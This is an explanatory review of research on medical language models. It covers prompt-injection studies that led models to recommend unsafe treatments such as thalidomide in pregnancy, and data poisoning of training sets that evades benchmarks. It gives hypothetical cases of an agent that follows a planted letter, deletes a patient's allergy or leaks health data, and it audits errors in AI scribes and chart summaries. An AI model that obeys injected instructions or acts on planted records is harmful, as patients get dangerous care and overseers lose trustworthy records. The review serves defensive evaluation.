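*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. In half of them, a program added instructions to the patient's message before it reached the model, sometimes with invented research to support them.

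The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 that were not manipulated. In 75 of the manipulated conversations, the bad advice was still there two turns later. The paper gives an attack success rate of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios, but it seems to have swapped two categories. Its list contains five such scenarios, or 45 conversations, and the reported refusals imply that the attack succeeded in 42 of them (93.3%).

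One of these scenarios led models to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The researchers ran it five times each on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the attack succeeded in 14 of the 15 attempts. The flagship models of late 2025 were therefore vulnerable, but one scenario isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks work.

In that experiment, malicious code altered the message in the user's browser. The sender of a referral letter has less control, because the instruction arrives in a document and not in the user's request. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) compared the two positions on 13 older open models. Instructions in the user's message led to severely harmful answers 80% of the time on average, compared with 28% for instructions in a retrieved document. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the rates were 65.7% and 7.8%. *DecodingTrust-Agent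 Platform (DTap)* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also found that direct attacks were generally more effective than indirect ones in medicine.

The absolute rates in *MPIB* are probably too high. The LLM judge gave unreadable verdicts on 27% of the answers to manipulated prompts, and the researchers counted all of those answers as harmful. The test also assumed that the system had already retrieved the planted document. An attacker who posts a false guideline online cannot be sure the system will retrieve it, but a letter in Mrs Keller's file will reach any summariser that reads the whole chart.

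### Warnings, filters and second checks

Warning the model helps, but not reliably. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a warning lowered three models' failure rates by 10 to 14 points, roughly half the average improvement in Omar and colleagues' study. In *MPIB*, a combination of filters reduced the rate of severe harm caused by planted documents from 53.1% to 37.5% for the medical model Meditron-70B, but the share of harmless questions it wrongly refused rose from 16.0% to 33.6%.

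Giving the model a search tool can help more. On the hardest questions in MedMisBench, search reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate from 81.5% to 16.1%, though the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still failed on 40.7% with it. A model can use search to find out that a guideline doesn't exist, but not to check whether Mrs Keller really had a particular blood test.

Having several models discuss each case, so that they could catch one another's mistakes, provided little protection in *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026), because every model read the same planted text. The study used 591 exam questions and added a passage to each case that argued for a wrong answer. Some passages gave the model an instruction, but most resembled persuasive clinical notes. With Llama, the attack succeeded against 60.9% of a multi-agent system's correct answers, compared with 52.2% for a single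 model.

The table shows how several defences performed on that system, MDAgents. Attack success is the share of correct answers that changed to the attacker's choice.

| Defence | Attack success, Qwen | Attack success, Llama | Accuracy without an attack, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.7% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Detector that blocks suspicious records (PromptGuard 2) | 18.7% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
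| Filter that removes injected text (PromptArmor) | 15.0% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
| Model trained to resist injection (Meta-SecAlign) | Not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Most filters look for instructions, so they miss a planted note that reads like a specialist's opinion. The last defence in the table, which Sakib and colleagues designed, looks for unsupported opinions instead. It borrows the logic of a SOAP note:

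1. A small model separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
2. A larger model asks whether any of the judgments supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model checks each judgment against the findings and its own medical knowledge, without seeing the answer.
4. The program deletes the judgments that fail, and the system answers again.

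Models are better at rejecting planted text when they examine it separately. When Sakib and colleagues asked models to check text that had just misled them, the models rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases.

The checks cost about $2 per 1,000 records and changed only 0.2% of correct answers when there was no attack. The bigger drawback is losing good advice that the checking model cannot confirm. On the hardest questions, a true note raised the system's accuracy from 37% to 83%, but the defence removed so many of these notes that accuracy fell to 52%. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases.

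The defence also relies on the findings being true, so it would miss an invented test result like those in Omar and colleagues' cases. A hospital could catch that only by checking the source, for example by looking for a matching result in the laboratory's own system.

### Misinformation in the training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. Replacing just 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to spread medical errors. The increase was modest, at 4.8% more harmful responses according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. But the corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores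 would not notice the problem. The benchmarks probably missed it because they contain few questions about the targeted topics.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in *Nature Communications*, similarly reports that poisoned examples used to fine-tune an existing model did little to lower its benchmark scores.

An outsider could attempt the attack on general training data without breaking into any system. NYU Langone, the hospital system where Alber's team works, explains that an attacker could hide false articles on websites for automated collectors to pick up. An attacker would need access to a collection of clinical notes to tamper with it, but might need to change very little text. Ronaghi and colleagues used a billion tokens of family practice notes, and 0.001% of that is 10,000 tokens, or about 15 notes of typical length. It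 is unknown whether so few notes would have the same effect, because Alber and colleagues corrupted a much more general collection.

They propose screening a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The screen compares the claims in an answer with the database and flags those that don't match. It caught 91.9% of harmful content (its recall) and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall and PPV in a single number, so the PPV follows from the other two:

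PPV = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) = 0.80

In ordinary use, the PPV would probably be far lower. If half the content in the test was harmful, a PPV of 80% means the screen wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless content. At that rate, only about 4% of alarms would be correct in a clinic where one answer in 100 was harmful. NYU Langone reports that the screen runs in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware, so the main burden would be the time staff spend on false alarms. The screen also checks only general medical knowledge and cannot verify facts about a particular patient.

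### When the model can order, message and edit

A clinician may still question a bad summary from a model misled by false information, but a misled agent can act on that information before anyone reads it. The test agents in *PhysicianBench* (2026), for example, can search a patient's record, order drugs and scans, make referrals, book appointments and send messages to patients.

An attack can also last longer if the agent can write to the record. Suppose an agent follows the instruction hidden in the letter in Mrs Keller's file and deletes her penicillin allergy. Her record now contains an ordinary error, and deleting the letter will not restore the allergy entry. Neither the next model to read her chart nor a filter that looks for instructions will find anything suspicious. An agent that can both read charts and send messages could also be tricked into sending protected health information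 to the wrong person.

MedAgentBench, a widely used test of record-system agents, cannot measure these later effects because it never carries out the agents' orders. It gives agents 300 tasks written by physicians, checks only the format of their orders, and reports back that the orders succeeded. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) confirmed this in 1,000 runs. Agents placed 189 orders for services such as tests and referrals, and none were in the record system afterwards. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) also found that only three of the benchmark's tasks required a medication order, and added 15 more, all for potassium or magnesium.

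PhysicianBench saves what its agents write and gives each task a separate copy of the record system. It tests competence, not resistance to manipulation, but testers could use the same setup to plant a false letter, let one agent act on it, and see how a second agent responds to the altered record.

They would also need to run each task without the letter. In the medical tests on the DTap platform, ignoring a patient's allergy was by far the most common of eight kinds of harmful action even without an attack. If an agent prescribes penicillin to Mrs Keller after reading the planted letter, they would need the run without it to tell whether the letter was the cause.

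## Counting errors in the notes of three AI scribes

An AI scribe can put false information into a record without anyone planting it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. They found that 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error that survived a review designed to reject it. The measured error rate depended heavily on the reviewer's instructions. When they repeated the review on a sample of the notes with a more lenient instruction, the share with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

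### Mock consultations and unnamed products

No real patients took part. The consultations comprise all 57 from PriMock57, in which actors play the patients, 45 from ACI-Bench, and 40 that Fox and colleagues wrote. In 30 of their scripts, they deliberately included details that scribes tend to mishandle. These scripts did not inflate the overall error rate, since only 18.3% of the notes from them had a verified error, compared with 28.3% for ACI-Bench and 43.4% for PriMock57. Without the 40 consultations that Fox and colleagues wrote, the overall rate would rise to about 37%.

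Fox and colleagues call the products Scribes A, B and C. B and C were given replayed audio. A received the written transcript through a software connection, so it could not make speech-recognition errors, and it wrote two notes per consultation in different formats. Verified errors appeared in 21.3% of A's notes, 40.4% of B's and 42.3% of C's. The researchers decline to rank the products, and A's advantage in receiving a transcript is a good reason not to. That advantage also lowers the overall error rate, because A supplied half the notes. Weighting the products equally would raise the overall rate to about 35%.

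It is unclear exactly which versions of the software these figures describe, because the researchers had no version numbers and collected 121 of the notes in a pilot in June and the rest in August. They withheld the text of the notes because the vendors' terms restrict republication, but released the prompts, the verdicts and the supporting passages from the transcripts. All four authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI. They used none of its products in the study, but such a company benefits when buyers worry about errors and how to count them.

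### From 13,678 candidates to 618 findings

Language models did almost all of the searching and checking:

1. Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript twelve times. In eleven of these passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate, and the researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high.
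3. Two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each candidate. Both upheld 423 and both rejected 4,663.
4. A third model, GPT-5.4, settled the remaining 812 and upheld 195 of them.

That left 618 findings, about one in ten of the candidates that reached the reviewers. Some describe the same mistake, because several passes could pick it up. Using a model to group findings that a single correction would fix gave about 265 distinct errors, while a cruder grouping by similar wording gave between 352 and 529. The grouping does not affect the 31.3%, because each note counts only once however many findings it has.

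The procedure cannot count an error that none of the twelve passes found, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter removed. Fox and colleagues also ran the review only once, so they don't know how much the result would vary between runs.

### Wrong drugs, invented names and an examination by telephone

The table shows five of the most common kinds of error and one rare kind that Fox and colleagues single out.

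| Kind of error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines and allergies | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Doctor's diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| Invented calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 |
| Patient's account recorded as an examination | 42 | 13 | 10 |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Some of the medication errors substituted one name for another. Scribe C replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with the blood pressure drug nifedipine, and changed the skin cream Cetraben to the antihistamine cetirizine. Scribe B halved a paracetamol dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question is inaudible on the recording, but Scribe B noted an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having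 a heart attack.

The scribes invented identities in much the same way, by filling gaps in the recordings. One patient whose name was inaudible was recorded as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A man who introduced himself as John Smith was recorded as "a 32-year-old woman".

In one telephone consultation, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient but cannot. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section that describes the rash. This is more misleading than an invention like "Heart sounds normal" in Mrs Keller's note, because the rash was real, the patient had described it, and only the claim that a clinician had seen it was false. Fox and colleagues don't know how many of the other consultations were by telephone, so they cannot say how often scribes make this mistake.

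The missing diagnoses all came from Scribe A. In one consultation, the doctor tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, but the note includes only the advice and not the diagnosis. Both of Scribe A's note formats had this problem, so the cause is probably a design choice in the product.

In the retracted treatment case, a clinician proposes a thumb splint and immediately corrects this to a wrist brace, but the note reads "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues suggest that this is a new kind of error because it did not fit the categories they had taken from earlier studies (omission, addition, wrong output and misplaced text). The decision that it did not fit came from a single model call, which no person reviewed, and "wrong output" seems to describe the error well enough. The case is still useful for testers to copy because doctors often correct themselves aloud.

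A related and more common mistake was recording a plan as already done. One note lists an ECG as performed when the practice had not yet booked it, and another records a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Fox and colleagues count 46 findings of this kind, from all three products.

### Errors that a linked record would have prevented

None of the scribes had access to a patient record, whereas a hospital scribe connected to the EHR would usually know the patient's name, sex and visit date. Fox and colleagues therefore recalculated the rate without the invented identities, which lowered it to 27.3%, and then also without the invented dates, which lowered it to 24.8%. Only 37 of the 177 flagged notes had no errors besides invented identities or dates.

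The 24.8% does not predict results for connected scribes. A medication list might also prevent some of the drug errors, but a connected scribe could make mistakes this test could not reveal, such as copying an old dose from the chart after the doctor has changed it.

The adjustment also changes which product looks worst. Scribe C's rate fell from 42.3% to 30.3%, slightly below Scribe B's 31.9%. Both the original gap between them and the new one are too small to mean much.

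### Clinicians who accepted 45 of 46 errors

Sebastian Fox, the lead author and a physician, judged 30 items without knowing the models' verdicts. The items included 21 of the 618 findings, chosen at random, and Fox upheld 20 (95%, confidence interval 77% to 99%). A clinician with no other role in the study judged 16 different items and upheld all 12 findings among them (confidence interval 76% to 100%).

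These samples are small, but they limit how much of the headline rate could be false alarms. The true rate would be about 30% if 5% of the flagged notes were false alarms, and about 24% if 23% were, which is the pessimistic end of Fox's interval.

The remaining 13 items were candidates that the models had rated as important but rejected. The clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The whole study had 1,697 such candidates, so the 31.3% may leave out many errors that a doctor would want corrected.

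Another possibility is that clinicians tend to agree when shown a supposed error. The two clinicians accepted 45 of 46 items between them, and the test included no made-up errors. Adding a few would have shown whether they were judging the notes or simply accepting the flags.

The wording of the question may also matter. In a separate session, Fox considered whether the study should have counted ten omissions that the models had rejected. Fox said no to eight and abstained on two. The same doctor accepted all of the rejected candidates in the other session, but those were different items, and most of the ten showed only part of the note, so the contrast is weak evidence.

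### The same candidates, 9% or 79% verified

The error rate reported for a set of notes depends partly on the reviewers, their instructions, the definition of an error and the unit counted. Fox and colleagues measured the effect of two of these factors on a sample of 115 notes with 1,295 candidate errors.

Under the original, strict instruction, the reviewer had to refute a candidate error on any defensible ground, including reasonable clinical inference, normal documentation habits or lack of clinical importance, and reject it if uncertain. Under the lenient instruction, the reviewer had to decide whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

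| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates verified | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the reviewer's instruction from strict to lenient raised the number of verified errors from 121 to 1,023, with the same model, notes and transcripts. Every candidate error that passed the strict review also passed the lenient one. Switching the reviewer from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.5 affected the candidates less, but still roughly doubled the share of notes with an error.

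When Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 disagreed, GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude Opus 5 in 531 of 812 cases across the full study, although GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from the same company. The headline figure of one note in three is therefore close to one strict reviewer's figure, not midway between the two. A hospital that used GPT-5.5 alone, with the same instruction, would have reported an error in more than half of the notes.

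The experiment does not show which change to the instruction made the difference. The lenient version widened the definition of an error to include minor ones and dropped the instruction to reject doubtful cases. Changing one at a time would show how much of the difference comes from disagreement about which errors matter and how much from the burden of proof. The 79.0% is also biased upward, because Claude Opus 5 was reviewing candidates it had proposed itself and rated as at least moderately important.

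A strict count suits someone who wants a short list of errors that are hard to dispute, while a lenient count better reflects the work a conscientious doctor would face before signing a note. Neither result is the true error rate, and Fox and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

The choice also affects comparisons between products. The share of candidates verified was about 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best under the strict review, but only 1.2 times as high under the lenient one, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. A buyer that scores competing scribes, as Ontario did, needs to use the same review for all of them and should check whether the ranking holds under a different one. Searching and checking all 565 notes cost about $530 in model fees, so repeating the review under a second instruction is affordable.

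Fox and colleagues cite two studies by scribe vendors with similar findings. In one, treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation cut the rate of flagged content from 35.2% to 9.1%. In the other, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. Together with the 45 accepted items out of 46, these findings suggest that clinicians miss many errors on their own but accept most of the errors pointed out to them.

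### Omissions are easy to argue away

The strict review upheld 32.2% of the candidate errors in doses and measurements and 24.6% of those involving invented content, but only 6.1% of the omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but confirming an omission also requires deciding that the missing fact belonged in the note. A reviewer told to refute the candidate errors can often argue that it did not.

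To see why, Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 re-examine 40 of the rejected omissions. It classed 17 as unimportant and nine as unnecessary in that kind of note. It judged that ten concerned facts that appeared elsewhere in the note, three should have counted as errors, and one concerned a fact that nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.5 had been one of the original reviewers, so it was partly checking its own judgments.

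Whether the ten facts that appeared elsewhere count as omissions depends on the definition. If Mrs Keller's penicillin rash appears in a paragraph about her childhood but not under allergies, a doctor checking the allergy list before prescribing will miss it, although a reviewer who searches the whole note will find it. Fox and colleagues' instrument does not count this as an omission, but other researchers do. Fox and colleagues know of no audit that has measured how much the choice matters.

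The lenient instruction had its largest effect on candidate errors involving text in the wrong section of a note. The strict review upheld 4.3% of these candidates, and the lenient review upheld 88.5%.

### What 1.47% of sentences means for a note

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. The lowest rate comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), a study by the scribe company Tortus AI. It is low mainly because it is the percentage of sentences, not notes, that contain hallucinations.

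The researchers ran 18 experiments, most of them with different prompts for GPT-4, on 25 PriMock57 consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of the 450 resulting notes against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%). The notes left out relevant information from 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

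The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They classed 44% of the hallucinations as major but only 17% of the omissions, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm. This is true of individual errors, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions (286) as major hallucinations (84).

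The notes averaged 28.9 sentences. If hallucinations occurred independently, the chance that a note contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^28.9 = 0.35

The same result could therefore appear as 1.5% in a brochure or 35% in a safety report. If errors cluster, the true share of notes with errors must be lower than 35%, because a note with several errors counts only once.

Errors cluster in some notes. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A trainee doctor and a researcher read each script aloud, and the trainee checked the draft note for errors. The team found 127 errors in 44 notes, or 2.9 per note. If those errors had fallen at random, about 6% of the notes would have been error-free, but 30% were. For the 265 distinct errors reported by Fox and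 colleagues, the same calculation predicts that 37% of notes would contain errors, and 31% did.

In Asgari and colleagues' study, the hallucinations cluster by prompt. In one experiment, GPT-4 first listed the facts in the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This step was meant to improve accuracy, but the 25 notes contained 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total. Treating that experiment separately lowers the estimate from 35% to about 31%, and any clustering in the other experiments would lower it further.

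The average also does not show how much the prompts mattered. With one of the best prompts, 25 notes contained only three hallucinations, so at most 12% of those notes were affected (the interval is about 4% to 30% because the sample is small). Another experiment tested notes written by clinicians, and another asked the model to repair a deliberately bad note. The 1.47% is therefore an average over a development process and does not describe any scribe that a hospital could have bought.

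### Five audits, several units

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (2025), Anderson, Mohan and colleagues played 14 simulated visits to four commercial scribes and a free one, then checked each note against a list of the key facts from the visit. On average, 26.3% of the facts were wrong or missing. The free product did worst, at 46.1%, while the four commercial ones averaged about 21%. Only 36% of the facts were correct in all five products' notes.

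Anderson and colleagues also rated the potential harm of each error and judged that one could have been fatal. The doctor had planned to immediately admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis and start a named antibiotic, but the free scribe wrote that admission was being considered and that antibiotics would depend on confirming an infection.

Only one of these audits used live visits. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues had 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, rate 356 draft notes about their own patients in 2024. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and at least one error that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. They could have reported too few errors, both because they relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and because they had volunteered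 to try the scribe.

| Audit | Who looked for errors | Main result | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | Models told to refute each candidate | Error in 31% of notes | 23% |
| Biro and colleagues | Trainee doctors who had read out the scripts | Error in 70% of notes | 83% and 54% (two products) |
| Anderson and colleagues | Graders with a checklist | 26% of key facts wrong or missing | 76% |
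| Taylor and colleagues | Physicians reading their own drafts | Error in 32% of notes | 45% |
| Asgari and colleagues | Two doctors checking every sentence | 1.47% of note sentences hallucinated, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted | 90% |

Taylor and colleagues' 32% is the share of drafts that scored less than full marks. It is probably close to Fox and colleagues' 31% only by coincidence. Taylor and colleagues' figure includes anything that a busy physician noticed and thought worth marking down, while Fox and colleagues' includes only items for which two models found no acceptable explanation. The estimate of about 31% for Asgari and colleagues' notes measures something different again, because it excludes omissions.

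The last column varies so much partly because the teams searched for errors differently. A checklist of facts that should be in the note helps a grader find missing facts but does little to help them notice invented ones. Counting omissions by transcript sentence also inflates their number, since a patient may take three sentences to mention one fact. Products also differ. Biro and colleagues used the same method for both scribes, and omissions made up 83% of the errors for one and 54% for the other.

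Fox and colleagues point out that one comparison does use the same unit. They found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues' physicians reported. They say the two figures are consistent but don't prove that either is right, which seems fair given how different the methods are.

Other studies count errors in different units. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe with visual as well as audio input got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong in simulated medication histories, and only ten of those errors were omissions. Some of what scribes omit may be information that nobody said aloud, such as the label on a box of pills.

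Accuracy audits remain uncommon. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a *Lancet Digital Health* review of 52 studies of scribes found few formal checks of the notes and only four randomised trials.

### Do clinicians write better notes?

Fox and colleagues did not test any human-written notes, so their study cannot show whether the AI scribes' error rate of one note in three is worse than that of doctors.

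*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI scribe's notes with specialists' notes for 97 real visits. The specialists, who had not met the patients, wrote their notes from the recordings, and other clinicians rated both sets without knowing which was which. The raters reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the specialists' notes. They still preferred the AI note more often, by 47% to 39%, perhaps because it was more thorough and better organised.

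All the authors have commercial ties to Suki, the company whose scribe they tested, though the hallucination result is unfavourable to Suki. The 20% is striking because these specialists could replay the recording and had no patients waiting. Either people also add unsupported details, even under good conditions, or the raters were quick to call something a hallucination. Both explanations are reasons to compare the 31% with the 20%.

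An evaluation led by the US Veterans Health Administration was less favourable to the scribes. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Blinded raters scored the human notes higher in all five cases. NEJM Clinician reports that speakers had accents in two of the recordings, that one was noisy, and that both speakers wore masks in one.

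Both studies used versions of the PDQI-9, a scale on which raters score qualities such as accuracy, organisation and usefulness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on this scale had a correlation of only 0.07, so agreement was close to random. Averaging many raters' scores is more dependable than using one rater's score, but a good score does not mean a note is free of errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products left something out, but the evaluators rated all of their notes good or excellent.

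Results also depend on the patients' age. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of AI and human scribes over 710 emergency visits. The AI notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children.

Asgari and colleagues argue that their best prompts beat human note-takers. They compare one major hallucination and ten major omissions across 25 AI notes with earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. But the human figures, as they cite them, are not limited to major errors. With minor omissions included, the same AI notes averaged 3.4 omissions each, only slightly fewer than four. A different team produced the human figures using its own definitions, so this small gap could come from differences in how omissions were counted.

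All of these comparisons with AI scribes assess drafts, but a patient's record contains the version that the doctor has edited and signed. Taylor and colleagues' physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in their drafts, and they signed 143 of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. It is unknown how many errors that editing removed. To find out whether scribes make records more or less accurate, a study would have to use the same instrument to count errors in signed notes from doctors working with and without a scribe.

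## Checking chart summaries in a hospital record system

A chart summary is harder to check than a scribe's note because the reviewer may have to search hundreds of notes rather than a single conversation. In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint evaluating IP Insights, a summary tool in Epic's record system, across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that, in the study, a detector flagged nearly 12% of the facts in the summaries as hallucinations and the tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes.

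### About seven flagged facts per summary

Bodanki and colleagues collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. Their detector, an AI agent, splits each summary into single facts ("atomic content units") and flags those it classifies as hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared its output with physicians' judgments on five, and ran it on the other 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts.

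The headline "Twelve Percent of Time" makes the problem sound rarer than it is. The summaries averaged 60 facts, so the detector flagged about seven per summary on average. If the flagged facts were spread randomly across the summaries, almost every summary would contain at least one. Yesil Science calls the flagged facts fabricated, although such a detector may also flag a wrong date or a suspected diagnosis that the summary states as certain. The published rate does not separate harmless errors from dangerous ones.

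The detector agreed with the physicians on 286 of 295 facts (96.95%). Raw agreement makes the detector look better than it is because most facts are sound, but Cohen's kappa would still be about 0.85 if 12% of the facts were hallucinations. The true hallucination rate would be nearer 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms, and nearer 15% if they were all misses. More worryingly, all 295 facts came from five summaries, which can hardly represent the charts of seven hospitals.

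Yesil Science calls the tool's use of 5.8% of the notes cherry-picking, but a long hospital stay produces many routine notes that repeat one another, and a good summary may need only a few of them. To check whether the tool's selection was good, testers would have to look for important facts in the notes it left out.

One possible reason for the low figure is a limit on how much text the tool accepts. A trial registration on the website Syfrah describes an Epic chart summariser that accepts at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes, and selects recent notes automatically unless the clinician picks them. If IP Insights has a similar limit, the share would fall to 5.8% for a chart of about 500 notes.

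Running the tool again often gave a different summary. Of 385 regenerated pairs, 32.7% matched word for word and 37.9% matched in meaning. Both summaries in a pair can be accurate even if each omits something the other includes, but a clinician who sees only one cannot know what the other contained.

In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but only 46.1% used it frequently and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. In the same survey, 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the last figure as a sign of distrust. Given seven flagged facts per summary, it seems more worrying that nearly half were comfortable with so little verification.

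### Old doses, stopped drugs and unread letters

Summarising Mrs Keller's chart is harder than writing up her visit because the chart contains three ramipril doses: her original dose, the doubled dose in the hospital's letter and the halved dose in her family doctor's latest note. Each was correct when it was written. A summary that gives the hospital's dose is supported by a real document but is now wrong.

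The chart may also contradict itself. Her medication list still includes the aspirin she has stopped taking, with no note that she stopped. Her penicillin rash may be recorded only in a letter from fifteen years ago, which a tool that reads the latest 30 notes will miss.

When a doctor pastes last year's medication list into today's note, the old list gets today's date, so a summariser that gives more weight to recent notes will give more weight to the old list too.

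### Checking a summary one claim at a time

Automated checkers try to do what a careful reader would do with unlimited time. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system from Stanford University that works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the summary as simple claims, each stating one thing about the patient. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, call this step fact decomposition.
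2. The model does the same to every other note in the patient's record and stores the resulting facts in a searchable database.
3. For each claim, a search program retrieves the most relevant facts, using both meaning and shared words. Each fact comes with its date and the type of note it came from.
4. An LLM judge compares the claim with those facts and marks it "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".

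The first step affects how much of a summary can be checked. When Chung and colleagues split doctors' summaries into sentences, 19.8% of the sentences were too vague or incomplete to check, or were instructions or questions. Rewriting them as claims reduced this share to 0.4%.

In one example, a model summarised the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. The checker found support for 27 of the summary's 30 claims. It rejected the claim that doctors had put him on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, since nurses had recorded that the tube was for a procedure. A reader could easily miss this error, because the man did have both septic shock and a breathing tube.

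The checker also rejected a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because the retrieved facts mentioned other heart problems but not that one. If the search misses the only note that mentions the disease, the checker will reject a true claim.

The checker also accepts any error already in the record, so it would accept the invented test results in Omar and colleagues' cases. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) raises this objection to VeriFact, noting that the record can be noisy.

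### Does 93.2% beat a doctor?

Chung and colleagues tested the system on the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Each patient had two summaries, one written by a doctor and one by a model. Three clinicians judged each claim or sentence in the summaries, and the majority verdict became the reference. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), the best configuration matched the clinicians on 93.2% of statements, up from 92.7% in the preprint. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%.

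The preprint concludes that VeriFact probably checks facts better than the average clinician, but the two percentages measure different things. One compares the system with a consensus, and the other compares individual clinicians with one another. Suppose that each clinician matches the consensus 94% of the time and makes independent mistakes. Treating the verdict as a simple yes or no, two of them would then agree on

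0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887

or about 89% of statements. Clinicians who agree with each other 88.5% of the time may therefore match the consensus about as often as VeriFact does.

Agreement was also much lower, between 31% and 34%, on statements that at least one of the three clinicians had marked "not supported". Some drop is inevitable, because this selection excludes every statement that all three accepted. But agreement is also one third when one clinician objects and the other two accept the statement, since only one of the three possible pairs agrees. The reference standard is therefore weakest for the errors that a checker should find.

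In *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the dataset's documentation, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) caution that the dataset lacks many types of notes, including those from ordinary wards and outpatient visits. The doctors who wrote the original summaries had seen some of the missing notes, so a true statement in their summaries may have no support in the dataset.

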